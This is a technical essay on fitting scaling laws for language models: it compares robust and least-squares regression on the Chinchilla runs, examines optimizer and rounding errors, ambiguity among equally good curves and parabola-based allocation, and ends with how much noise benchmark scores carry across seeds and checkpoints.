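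The next table compares these choices for normal noise of 0.02 nats at a loss of 2.5. It includes the threshold of 0.05 from *Practical Scaling Laws*.

| Threshold | Equivalent in nats | Residuals within it | The fit is close to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 on losses | 0.001 | 4% | LAD |
| 0.001 on log-losses | 0.0025 | 10% | LAD |
| 1.345 standard deviations | 0.027 | 82% | A textbook Huber fit |
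| 0.05 on log-losses | 0.125 | Nearly all | Least squares |
| From the spread of the losses | About 0.5 | All | Least squares |

*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) first fits a reference law by weighted least squares, then computes the threshold from its residuals, using only the runs in the fit. It uses the same threshold for every candidate law, so a law cannot look better merely because its threshold is smaller. A bad run can still raise a threshold based on least-squares residuals, as it did in the five-run example, but the risk is smaller with many runs.

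### What happens when δ changes

Hoffmann and colleagues found that with thresholds above 0.001, the law fitted the low-compute runs too closely and predicted held-out larger runs poorly. Lowering the threshold below 0.001 did not change the predictions. *Theoretical Foundations of Scaling Law in Familial Models* reports the same pattern for models that can produce an answer at several depths.

The lack of change below δ = 0.001 is expected. If 10% of residuals are within the threshold, the fit is already close to LAD, and dividing δ by ten mostly divides the whole objective by ten. Any sufficiently small threshold would therefore give much the same fit, so the result doesn't single out 0.001 as the right value.

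The poor predictions at larger thresholds are more informative, because they suggest that the small threshold helped by limiting the influence of the formula's own errors. If the formula misses some small models by 0.05 in log-loss and the large ones by 0.005, least squares gives each of those small models ten times as much influence on the fit as each large one, while a threshold of 0.001 gives them equal influence.

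A developer could get a similar effect by giving small models less weight or leaving them out. That would be more transparent than a Huber fit, because a Huber fit down-weights any run with a large residual, including a large model's run that shows the curve starting to bend.

Hoffmann and colleagues' optimizer stopped too early because the objective was so small. Changing δ changes the size of the objective, so some of the differences between thresholds in their original sweep may reflect how far the optimizer ran. They describe the improvement in held-out predictions only in words, so its size is unknown.

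### Squared and Huber fits to the Chinchilla runs

Czech and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They fitted the same formula to 217 of the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, all with less than 10^21 FLOPs, using squared error on the losses, squared error on the log-losses, and a Huber loss. These runs exclude the five outliers discussed below.

The table gives their exponents and three results calculated from their constants. The exponent a equals β/(α + β) and determines how fast the best model size grows with compute. The next two columns give the predicted losses for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens and for Chinchilla. The last column gives the model size that minimizes the predicted loss with Chinchilla's compute. The bottom row is the Huber fit from *Chinchilla Scaling*, which also includes 23 larger runs.

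| Fit | α | β | a | Loss, 1 billion | Loss, Chinchilla | Best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, losses | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.566 | 2.525 | 2.023 | 126 billion |
| Least squares, log-losses | 0.352 | 0.443 | 0.557 | 2.525 | 2.014 | 114 billion |
| Huber | 0.324 | 0.408 | 0.557 | 2.528 | 1.981 | 118 billion |
| Huber, 240 runs | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.513 | 2.530 | 1.974 | 73 billion |

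The exponent β falls by 0.051 between the first and third rows, but a falls by only 0.009, because α falls too and a depends only on the ratio of the two exponents. A developer who uses the law to divide a compute budget between model size and data would therefore make nearly the same decision with either penalty. The recommended sizes differ by about 7%, and the loss is so flat near the best size that a 7% error barely raises it.

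The choice of penalty matters more to a developer who wants to forecast the loss. All the fits agree to within 0.005 nats for the model with 1 billion parameters, which is inside the range of the data. At Chinchilla's scale, the Huber forecast is 0.042 nats below the least-squares one, a difference as large as the effect of two doublings of compute.

Most of that difference comes from the irreducible loss E, which is 1.905 nats in the least-squares fit and 1.827 in the Huber fit. The runs provide little direct information about E because their losses are all well above it. A robust penalty does not fix this. When Schaipp applied the usual Huber procedure to 246 runs from another study, he got an estimate of E close to zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict text almost perfectly. He found that adding a small penalty on extreme values of log E helped.

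Czech and colleagues' comparison cannot show which forecast is right, because it doesn't test the laws on larger runs. It does suggest that something other than normal noise separates the two penalties. If the formula were right and the noise normal, least squares would be the most precise method, and the variance of the gap between the two estimates would equal the difference between their variances. *Chinchilla Scaling* gives its Huber estimate of β a standard error of about 0.02. The gap should then have a standard deviation of about

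0.02 × √(1 − 1/1.57) = 0.012

where 1.57 is the variance of LAD relative to least squares. The Huber estimate is actually 0.035 below one least-squares estimate and 0.051 below the other. This calculation is rough, because β is less certain when the 23 largest runs are missing. Still, gaps of three or four standard deviations point to heavy tails, unequal noise or an error in the formula, though they don't show which.

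The choice of runs affects the allocation much more than the penalty does. Adding the 23 larger runs lowers a from 0.557 to 0.513 and the recommended model size from 118 billion to 73 billion parameters. A little of this may be because the two Huber fits used different software. Other choices of data can matter too. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that adding measurements from partway through training greatly improved the fit of scaling laws.

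Comparisons between published fits also depend on the optimizer. Mlodozeniec and Frei checked the standard Huber procedure on four real ladders and found that it left the fitting loss between 2% and 180% above its minimum. Two papers could therefore fit the same runs with the same penalty and still get different constants. In Czech and colleagues' comparison, the least-squares results, at least, are reliable, since two separate programs agreed on them to three decimal places.

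### Losses or log-losses

Taking logarithms is a separate choice from using a Huber loss, although the usual recipe combines them. For small residuals, the squared log-residual is close to the squared residual divided by the square of the run's loss, so a run with a loss of 4 nats gets a quarter of the weight of a run with a loss of 2. Taking logarithms therefore gives less weight to small or briefly trained models because their losses are higher. A Huber loss often gives these models less weight too, but it does so when they fit badly.

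In the Chinchilla comparison, taking logarithms alone reduces a from 0.566 to 0.557, the same value as in the Huber fit. However, it accounts for only 0.008 of the 0.042-nat change in the forecast, so most of that change comes with the Huber loss.

In theory, the right choice depends on how the noise varies with the loss. If the errors are normal, squared error on the losses is most efficient when their spread in nats is the same at every scale, while squared error on the log-losses is most efficient when their spread is a constant percentage of the loss. The losses in a language-model ladder may differ by only a factor of two, so these two assumptions are hard to tell apart with a modest number of runs.

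Czech and colleagues fitted both losses and log-losses on simulated ladders with equal noise in nats. They combined three noise levels, two to four compute budgets, and 4 to 32 runs per budget, with 256 random draws for each combination. Typical errors were slightly larger with log-losses, as the theory predicts, but the worst error in *a* was smaller, at 44% compared with 74% for losses.

The worst cases don't show that log-losses are more robust, because the two programs also represented the constants differently. Czech and colleagues attribute the 74% error mainly to this difference. When they fitted the losses with a numerically more stable method, which solves for E, A and B exactly at each trial value of α and β, the worst error was 34%.

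### The five outlying runs

The reconstructed Chinchilla data contain five runs that fit the formula very badly. They used about 10^19 FLOPs, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* leaves them out of its main fit and says the reason for their high losses is unclear.

The five runs, though, all have fewer training tokens per parameter than any other run in the data, with less than 0.4 each, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. At 10^19 FLOPs, a ratio that low means a model with more than 2 billion parameters trained on less than about 0.8 billion tokens.

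The formula predicts a higher loss for such a lopsided run, but the predicted increase is much too small. With the constants from the 240-run fit, a model at the 0.4 limit would have a loss of 3.24 nats, 11% more than the best model for the same compute. A loss 70% higher than the best model's would be about 5 nats. That is also the top of the color scale from which the researchers read the losses, so the true values could be higher still.

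The errors are probably systematic, because random accidents would be unlikely to raise the loss in exactly the five runs with the least data per parameter. The formula may fail for models trained on so little data, or the training settings may have been unsuitable for such short runs.

The runs also have high leverage, because few others have so little data. This makes them hard for any penalty to resist. *Chinchilla Scaling* gives Huber fits with and without them:

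| Constant | Without the five runs | With them |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.817 (standard error 0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| α | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| B | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| β | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |

The constants for model size, A and α, hardly change, but those for data change a lot. B becomes six times larger, with a standard error far larger than the estimate, and β rises by about four times its original standard error. The changes in B and β partly cancel for typical amounts of data, but the forecast loss for Chinchilla still rises from 1.97 to about 2.01 nats. Switching from a Huber loss to least squares on the 217 runs has roughly the same effect on the forecast.

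*Chinchilla Scaling* lists the allocation exponent a as about 0.51 both with and without the outliers, which would mean that the outliers do not affect the balance between model size and data. The value with outliers appears to be a mistake, because that fit has α = 0.345 and β = 0.452, which give a = 0.452/0.797, or 0.567. With those constants, the best model for Chinchilla's compute would have about 124 billion parameters instead of 73 billion, and about 6 tokens per parameter. The paper's text gives 25.6 tokens per parameter for the fit with outliers, which doesn't match the constants at that scale either.

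Adding the five runs to the 217-run set lets us compare both penalties. The Huber fit here uses a threshold of 0.001 and different software from the earlier comparison, so its starting value of β differs slightly.

| Fit | β without the five runs | β with them | a without them | a with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.459 | 0.680 | 0.566 | 0.642 |
| Huber | 0.396 | 0.499 | 0.548 | 0.596 |

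The Huber loss cuts the change in β by about half and the change in a by about a third, but five of the 222 runs still move β by 0.10. The results also support the view that the outliers change a with either penalty.

To see why so few runs have this much influence on a nearly LAD fit, suppose a change in the curve reduces the absolute log-residual of each outlier by 0.1, or 0.5 in total. The change lowers the total absolute residual across all runs if it adds less than 0.5 to the other 217 runs combined, an average of 0.0023 each. That is about half the typical residual of 0.0047. The data constants can change enough to reduce the outliers' residuals this way because the other runs do not determine them very precisely.

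A penalty that levels off at large residuals, such as Tukey's bisquare, could remove the five runs' influence if the optimization started from a good fit. But a simpler solution is to fit the law only over the range where the formula works. A developer who plans to train with 20 tokens per parameter has little reason to include runs with fewer than 0.4. It is better to set this limit in advance, using only model size and amount of data, because deleting the runs with the highest losses can hide a problem with the formula.

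Stating a limit also lets readers know where the law applies. A Huber fit to all the runs gives a single formula that seems to cover every case, but it would still be badly wrong for models trained on very little data.

### Which fit predicts larger runs better?

The comparisons so far show how much the constants change, but a developer needs to know which fit forecasts better. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* includes a small test of this. It fitted the Chinchilla formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^16 FLOPs, once with the usual Huber recipe and once with squared error. It then measured the average Huber loss of each fit's predictions on held-out runs, which used up to about 1,000 times as much compute.

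Dividing the average Huber loss by 0.001 and adding 0.0005 converts it to a mean absolute log-residual, because nearly all the held-out residuals are far beyond the threshold of 0.001. The table gives the results for two held-out sets. The first varies model size and data at large compute budgets, and the second varies batch size at smaller budgets.

| Fit | Fitted runs | Large held-out runs | Runs with other batch sizes |
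|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.099 |
| Squared error | 0.010 | 0.107 | 0.100 |
| Huber, with extra batch-size runs in the fit | 0.012 | 0.119 | 0.099 |

The Huber fit reduces the error on the large runs by about 15%, a useful but modest improvement. On the other held-out set, the two penalties give nearly the same error. The third row shows that adding runs with different batch sizes, which the Chinchilla formula cannot distinguish, worsened the large-run forecasts more than switching to squared error did.

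The 15% improvement may not come entirely from the penalty. The two fits used different optimizers, and accuracy was measured with the Huber loss, which may favor the method that minimizes it. The result comes from one family of models, all with at most 2 billion parameters. A fairer test would use the same optimizer for both fits and report the errors in nats.

Both forecasts are also poor. An average error of 9% at a loss of 2.5 nats would be more than 0.2 nats, far larger than any plausible training noise. The paper's own formula, which models batch size and training steps separately, had an average error of about 0.026 on the same large runs. It was fitted by least squares on the log-losses, and the paper reports that a Huber loss gave similar results. In this experiment, the new formula fitted by least squares was much more accurate than the standard formula fitted robustly, though the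 new formula was also fitted to more varied runs.

None of these tests isolates the effect of heavy-tailed noise. A simulation could do so by starting with a known scaling law, adding Student-t errors or occasional bad runs, and comparing the forecasts from both penalties with the true loss. Czech and colleagues made 46,080 fits to simulated ladders in their main test with noise, but they used only normal noise and no Huber fits, so their simulations could not reveal any advantage from robust regression.

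The most useful simulation would vary where bad runs occur as well as how often. The Chinchilla outliers made up only 2% of the data, but they distorted the Huber fit because they were all at one edge of the data. A simulation that scattered bad runs evenly would make the Huber loss look more robust than it was on the Chinchilla data.

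## How much forecast error comes from something other than noise?

On the Chinchilla runs, switching from squared error to a Huber loss changed the forecast for a large model by about 0.04 nats. Several less discussed factors can change a forecast by at least that much, even when the noise has no heavy tail. They include when the optimizer stops, how many decimal places a paper reports, which of several equally good curves the software returns, and how researchers count a model's parameters.

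### An optimizer that stopped early

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance between model size and data in three ways. Two gave about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for Chinchilla. The third, the five-constant fit, implied about 70.

*Chinchilla Scaling* attributes the conflict to a fault in the optimization, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. An optimizer adjusts the constants until further changes barely improve the objective. Hoffmann's team averaged the Huber losses over their runs instead of summing them. With a threshold of 0.001, a run with a residual of about 0.005 has a loss of about 0.000004, so the average was also tiny and the optimizer stopped before it reached the minimum. Summing the losses over 400 runs would have made every remaining improvement 400 times larger.

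The same fault made the confidence intervals far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the law to resampled data, but each refit stopped close to its starting point, so the results barely differed. Their interval for the allocation exponent *a* ran from 0.454 to 0.455. The replication's 80% interval was about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, a correctly computed interval 0.001 wide would require about 600,000 runs, 2,500 times the replication's 240.

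Rounding also added error. The published paper gives β as 0.28, while comments in its source file give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounding multiplies the data term by (10^11)^0.0049, making it 13% too large. That adds about 0.04 nats to the predicted loss, as much as the change of penalty did at Chinchilla's scale.

The table applies three sets of constants to Chinchilla's compute budget.

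| Constants | Best model size | Tokens per parameter | Forecast loss for Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 32 billion | 93 | 1.937 |
| Original, unrounded | 41 billion | 59 | 1.921 |
| Replication | 73 billion | 18 | 1.974 |

The unrounded ratio rises slowly with compute and reaches 70 at about seven times this budget. The replication used a reconstructed part of the data, so the optimizer may not explain the whole gap between the last two rows.

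If the replication's constants are right, the early stop harmed the loss forecast more than the training plan. The forecast was 0.053 nats too low. Training the recommended 41-billion-parameter model would have raised the loss by only 0.003 nats, equivalent to wasting about 11% of the compute, because loss changes little with model size near the best size.

### Different curves that fit equally well

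Even a perfect optimizer returns a single curve, and very different curves may fit almost as well. Take these two invented laws:

Curve 1: L = 1.80 + 1.2 × (C/10^18)^−0.15

Curve 2: L = 1.70 + 1.292 × (C/10^18)^−0.131

| Compute in FLOPs | Curve 1 | Curve 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.000 | 2.992 | −0.008 |
| 10^19 | 2.650 | 2.656 | 0.006 |
| 10^20 | 2.401 | 2.407 | 0.005 |
| 10^21 | 2.226 | 2.223 | −0.003 |
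| 10^24 | 1.951 | 1.911 | −0.040 |

Across a ladder from 10^18 to 10^21 FLOPs, the curves never differ by more than 0.008 nats. At 10^24 FLOPs, they differ by five times that. The second curve reaches 1.951 nats with a little over a quarter of the compute the first requires.

Changing the penalty does not remove this ambiguity, because every penalty is computed from the residuals at the observed runs, where the two curves are nearly the same. With normal noise of 0.01 nats, a developer would need about three copies of the four-run ladder to separate the curves by two standard deviations with least squares. With LAD, the developer would need four or five, because LAD uses normally distributed data less efficiently.

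Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a way to find the full range of such curves. They first rewrite the law so that raising any of its constants never lowers the predicted loss of a run in the ladder. They do this by measuring size and data relative to the smallest values in the ladder and replacing each exponent α with e^−α. A range for every constant then defines a box of possible curves, and two opposite corners give the lowest and highest predictions for each run.

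If every curve in a box predicts between 2.40 and 2.45 nats for a run whose actual loss was 2.50, they all miss that run by at least 0.05. Combining these minimum errors over all the runs gives a lower limit on the fitting loss anywhere in the box. The algorithm discards a box if its limit is higher than the lowest fitting loss found so far, and otherwise splits it in two and repeats the test. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance. A second search uses the same limits to find the highest and lowest forecasts among nearly optimal curves.

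Mlodozeniec and Frei studied four real ladders with between 81 and 149 runs each: Chinchilla, Llama 3, the models from Krajewski and colleagues' study, and an open set called Delphi. They fitted each with the standard Huber procedure from 3,125 starting points, then looked for other curves with the same or a lower fitting loss. At 300 times the largest training compute, these curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 on one ladder, 146 on another, and amounts in between on the other two.

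Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so these ratios correspond to small differences in nats. Around Chinchilla's scale, multiplying compute by 14 lowers the predicted loss by about 0.06 nats, and multiplying it by 146 lowers it by about 0.09. Both reductions are still larger than the 0.04 nats from changing the penalty.

Part of the disagreement comes from the poor optimization described earlier, and a better optimizer would rule out some of the alternatives. Mlodozeniec and Frei could not say how many, because finding guaranteed ranges for five-constant laws at such small tolerances took more computing power than they had. They instead searched for the extreme curves from 20 starting points, so the true ranges may be wider.

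Mlodozeniec and Frei designed a synthetic ladder to make the fit ambiguous. They generated ten losses between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOPs with 2% noise, then fitted the three-constant law L = E + A/C^α. Two fits whose fitting losses were less than 0.12% apart differed 74.6-fold in compute. Because the data were designed to be ambiguous, the example shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

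The formula fitted in the example also has the wrong shape, which no search over its constants can fix. The losses came from a power law whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along the ladder. Extended to 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, that curve gives a loss of 0.045, but every fit within 1% of the best predicts between 0.12 and 0.24. These fits are too pessimistic because the three-constant law fits the change of slope as an approach to a floor. When the formula has the wrong shape, the range of predictions from near-equal fits can therefore exclude the true loss.

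Robust regression reduces only the uncertainty that comes from heavy-tailed noise. Under Student-t noise with 3 degrees of freedom, the best possible fit has standard errors 29% smaller than those of least squares. If a forecast interval covered a 74.6-fold range of compute, shrinking it by 29% on a logarithmic scale would leave a 21-fold range.

Mlodozeniec and Frei tested only the Huber loss on log-residuals and consider the best penalty for scaling laws an open question. They do report informally that penalties on log-residuals extrapolated better than squared error or a Huber loss on raw residuals.

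### Fitting parabolas

Instead of fitting the five-constant law, many developers choose several compute budgets, train models of different sizes at each, and fit a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of model size. The bottom of each parabola gives the best size for that budget, and a straight line through these sizes on logarithmic axes gives the trend with compute. Czech and colleagues list DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among the users of this method.

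Fitting a parabola to the loss curve can give wrong answers even without noise. At a fixed compute budget, a larger model gets less data, so the curve combines a falling size term with a rising data term. If the exponents α and β are equal, the curve is symmetric about its lowest point, and the parabola's minimum matches that point exactly. Otherwise, one side is steeper, which shifts the parabola's minimum away from it.

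Czech and colleagues generated exact losses at budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOPs, with the sizes centered perfectly on the true optimum. The table gives the resulting error in the recommended number of training tokens at 10^24 FLOPs.

| Range of sizes tried | Chinchilla's exponents (0.34 and 0.28) | Exponents of 0.465 and 0.155 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 2 times the best | −0.3% | −1.7% |
| 1/4 to 4 times | −1.3% | −6.5% |
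| 1/8 to 8 times | −2.9% | −13.9% |
| 1/16 to 16 times | −5.1% | −23.1% |

In these simulations, the shift is the same at every budget, so the trend has the right slope but the wrong level. In a real experiment, developers don't know the best model size in advance and may center the sizes they test on the wrong one. If this centering error grows with compute, the slope is wrong too. Noise-free simulations that combined such a drift with unequal exponents produced errors of up to 35%.

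On the real Llama 3 runs, the parabola method recommended about 60% more training tokens than a direct fit of the five-constant law. Czech and colleagues estimate that following this recommendation at the budget of Meta's largest Llama 3 model would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. After they removed off-center points and budgets with little curvature, the two methods nearly agreed. The main problem was therefore the placement of the runs, and a robust penalty on the parabolas would not necessarily correct it.

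The waste costs real money, but it equals only about a tenth of a doubling of compute. As with the early-stopping fault, a large error in the recommended allocation makes the trained model only slightly worse.

### How the software represents the law

How a program searches for the constants also matters. The table adds two cruder methods to the earlier comparison of worst errors in *a* from Czech and colleagues' simulation with normal noise. Each method made 9,216 fits.

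| Method | Worst error in *a* |
|---|---|
| Parabolas | 716% |
| Direct fit from one random start | 296% |
| Direct fit from many starts, squared error on losses | 74% |
| Direct fit from many starts, squared error on log-losses, searching over log E, log A and log B | 44% |
| Search over α and β only, squared error on losses | 34% |

The 74% and 34% errors come from the same objective and differ only because of the search. In a search over all five constants, the objective is very steep in the exponents and almost flat in A and B. On one noise-free example, the largest curvature was 3.5 × 10^11 times the smallest. An optimizer can therefore improve the exponents and meet its stopping rule while A and B are still far from their best values.

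The last method avoids this by searching only over the two exponents, α and β, which reduces the ratio of curvatures to about 11. This works because the law is linear in E, A and B once those are fixed. Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that the shortcut does not carry over directly to the Huber loss on log-residuals. A developer who wants that standard robust penalty has to rely on many starting points or a slower guaranteed search instead.

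These are worst cases from a hard test, with noise of 0.05 to 0.2 nats (mostly above realistic levels), very unequal exponents, and model sizes that drifted off center. Typical errors for the three better methods were much closer together. But a developer usually fits one ladder once, so a rare optimizer failure matters about as much as a rare bad run.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The best-known disagreement about scaling laws is over how fast model size should grow with compute. Kaplan and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.73 in 2020, while Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated about 0.49 in the Chinchilla paper. If compute grows a thousandfold, the model should be 155 times larger under the first exponent and 30 times larger under the second. On the Chinchilla data, replacing squared error with a Huber loss changed the exponent by only 0.009, which would change the recommended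 growth by about 6% over the same range.

Explanations of this gap concern how researchers set up the training runs and counted their parameters and compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two. Porian and colleagues (2024) reconciled the results by correcting the count of compute used by the network's last layer, the length of the warmup (the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises), and optimizer settings that should have varied with scale. Pearce and Song (2024) attributed much of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues not counting embedding parameters, which convert tokens into vectors.

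All of these can affect small models more than large ones, which tilts the fitted curve. Suppose every parameter count is 40 million too high. A model with 42 million parameters then appears almost twice as large, while one with 10 billion barely changes. This squeezes the small models together on a logarithmic axis, so the loss falls more steeply against the reported size. The slope at true size N increases by a factor of (N + 40 million)/N, which is about 2 at 42 million parameters and close to 1 at 10 billion.

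Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data after adding constants from about −40 million to +40 million to the models' parameter counts. Across that range, the fitted α rose from 0.199 to 0.481, and the irreducible loss E rose from 1.565 to 1.897 nats. The losses were the same in every fit, so outliers in them did not cause the shift.

### The case that scaling laws are sturdy

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that Chinchilla's main advice is reliable. They found three ways to interpret the model sizes in the original paper, which differ by up to 15.2%. Under all three, the fitted constants were similar and the best ratio stayed close to 20 tokens per parameter.

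They then distorted the sizes. Multiplying every size by the same factor mostly changed the constant A rather than the exponents, even for very large factors. The best ratio shifted but did not depend on compute. Random errors in the sizes mainly widened the confidence intervals. Only errors that varied systematically with scale, such as the added constant, changed the trend in the ratio.

This is good evidence for the 20-to-1 rule, but weaker evidence about loss forecasts. Schaeffer and colleagues distorted the model sizes and not the losses, so they did not test the effect of bad runs such as the five Chinchilla outliers, which do change the recommended split of compute between model size and data. The paper's conclusion also concerns that split, which is usually easier to get right than the loss at a distant scale.

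Delphi, a set of open models from the Marin project, provides more direct evidence about loss. The models were trained with one recipe at budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team registered a forecast for the largest run in advance, using 300 times less compute than that run. The run had 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens, and its final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. For a loss of about 2 nats, 0.2% is 0.004 nats, or roughly the change in loss from a sixth of a doubling of compute.

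Delphi is also one of the four ladders on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found widely differing fits. The accurate forecast there is compatible with that finding, because the chosen curve can be right even when other curves are plausible. Still, one accurate forecast is limited evidence of how often the method works.

The model card does not specify the penalty used in the fit, so Delphi's success is not evidence for either least squares or robust regression. The success may be due more to the recipe than to the penalty. The recipe sets the learning rate by a rule that includes a correction for longer training runs, so developers don't have to tune each size separately. If the rule works equally well at every scale, small and large models should lie on the same curve.

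### Choosing which runs to train

A developer can reduce ambiguity by training the runs for which the plausible curves' predictions differ most. Mlodozeniec and Frei describe one such method, from *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li et al., 2026). It keeps several distinct fits, estimates how much each possible new run would reduce uncertainty at the target scale, and weighs that against the run's cost.

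A smaller run can be more informative than the largest one. At 10^22 FLOPs, the two invented curves from earlier differ by 0.015 nats. At 10^17 they differ by 0.048, nearly five times the assumed noise, so a single run there could separate them with 100,000 times less compute. But very small models are the most likely to be poorly tuned or to depart from the formula. An error of 0.05 nats from either cause would cancel the advantage and could make the wrong curve fit better.

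*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* recommends considering the number of models, their sizes and their training tokens together when planning a ladder. Its experiments suggest that scaling laws may have fewer degrees of freedom than people usually assume. If so, a developer could take some constants from earlier ladders instead of estimating all five again. That would rule out many of the curves that fit almost equally well, but a borrowed constant might not suit the new models.

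### Testing on larger runs

When several curves have nearly the same fitting loss, the loss cannot show which one extrapolates best. The held-out test suggested earlier for choosing a Huber threshold can be used to compare their extrapolations, and it also works for comparing formulas and optimizers.

A held-out run has to be far enough beyond the fitted budgets for a forecast error to be visible. The two invented curves differ by only 0.015 nats at 10^22 FLOPs, compared with 0.040 at 10^24. Delphi's held-out runs are at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs, or about 3, 27 and 275 times the largest budget in its fit, so they show how the error grows with distance. Marin also trained some of these models with several random seeds, which helps to distinguish a bad forecast from an unlucky run.

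Holding out the largest runs makes forecasts less accurate, because those runs carry so much information about the slope. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a follow-up on models that continue training with a different data mix, lets readers remove the largest runs from the fit and see the held-out predictions get worse. In the earlier five-run ladder from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOPs, removing the largest run raises the standard deviation of the forecast at 10^24 from 1.64 to 2.51 times the standard deviation of a single run. A method that does badly in the held-out test might therefore do better when fitted to the full ladder.

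Once the test is over, the held-out runs should go back into the fit. Adding a sixth run at 10^22 FLOPs to that ladder cuts the standard deviation by 30%, from 1.64 to 1.15. Replacing least squares with the best possible fit would give about the same reduction if the noise were Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom.

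## What noise do benchmark scores carry, and which regression suits it?

Benchmark scores lie between 0 and 100%, so their standard deviation can't exceed 50 points. This rules out infinite variance, the case in which least squares fails worst. But the noise still depends on the number of questions and on the score itself, and many fits transform the score in a way that magnifies errors near 0 and 100%.

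### Sampling error

If a benchmark's n questions are a random sample from a large pool, and a model would answer a share p of that pool correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Questions | Standard error at 50% correct | Standard error at 95% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |

The variance is 5.3 times larger at a score of 50% than at 95%, but least squares on raw scores gives both scores the same weight.

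As with losses measured on the same documents, part of this error shifts all the models' scores together and doesn't appear as scatter around the curve. For example, if half the questions are so easy that every model gets them right, and the rest so hard that none does, every model scores exactly 50%. Let p_i be a model's chance of answering question i correctly, and let p be the mean of p_i over the n questions. With the questions fixed and the answers independent, the variance of the score is Σp_i(1 − p_i)/n², which is never larger than p(1 − p)/n.

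### Scores near 0 and 100%

Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. The logit of a score p, log(p/(1 − p)), turns the simplest such curve into a straight line, which is easy to fit. But with n questions, the standard error of the logit is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), which grows as p nears 0 or 1. With 100 questions, it is 0.20 at 50% correct, 0.46 at 95% and 1.0 at 99%.

A model that would answer 99% of the pool correctly has a 37% chance of getting all 100 questions right, and the logit of a perfect score is infinite. A common fix is to count half a question as wrong, which gives a logit of about 5.3. If the model had missed two questions, the logit would be 3.9. For a model that scores about 50%, a difference of two questions changes the logit by only 0.08.

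Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem for low scores. Researchers often rescale scores so that the expected score from guessing is zero. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses will score below 25% nearly half the time, which makes its rescaled score negative, and a negative score has no logit.

Heavy-tailed residuals in a logit fit may therefore come from the transformation. A Huber or LAD fit would limit their influence, but it is simpler to pass the prediction through the S-shaped curve and compare it with the raw score.

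### Variation between seeds and checkpoints

For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights. They tested 21 checkpoints of each model on 13 benchmarks. The table shows six of the benchmarks, with final scores averaged over the ten models. The last two columns are averages over all the checkpoints, and the sampling errors come from the paper's 95% confidence intervals. COPA and HellaSwag test everyday reasoning, HumanEval programming, ARC-Challenge school science, and MMLU academic knowledge.

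| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Standard deviation between seeds | Sampling standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 | 4.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |

On most of these benchmarks, seeds cause about half as much variation as the sampling formula predicts, as expected when all the models answer the same questions. MMLU is the exception. The models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that guesses may favor one answer letter, so its answers are right or wrong together. When Madaan and colleagues scored the text of each answer instead of its letter, the standard deviation between seeds fell to 0.22 and the average score rose to 37.5%.

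*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) examined eight seeds of a smaller, 410-million-parameter model question by question. It scaled the variation between seeds so that independent random answers would give 0.32. The variation was about 0.20 on MMLU and two other benchmarks, so different seeds gave nearly the same answers. HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge were noisier. The paper attributes this to wrong answers that are almost as probable as the right ones, so a small change in the model can flip its choice.

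It is too expensive to train a large model many times with different random seeds just to measure noise. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether a single run could be used instead. They trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, the variation among a single run's last checkpoints closely tracked the variation between starting weights (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86). A developer can therefore use one run to judge which benchmarks are noisy.

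Their account suggests that checkpoint noise is mild. They treat checkpoint scores as independent and normally distributed, and report that their data appear to fit this assumption. On ARC-Challenge, the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models spanned 1.7 points. Thirty normally distributed values typically span about four standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Bhagia and colleagues measured 0.40 on the same benchmark for a model of similar size. But large errors occasionally occur, such as the 28-point drop on MMLU-Pro at one checkpoint in the K2 Team's training records.

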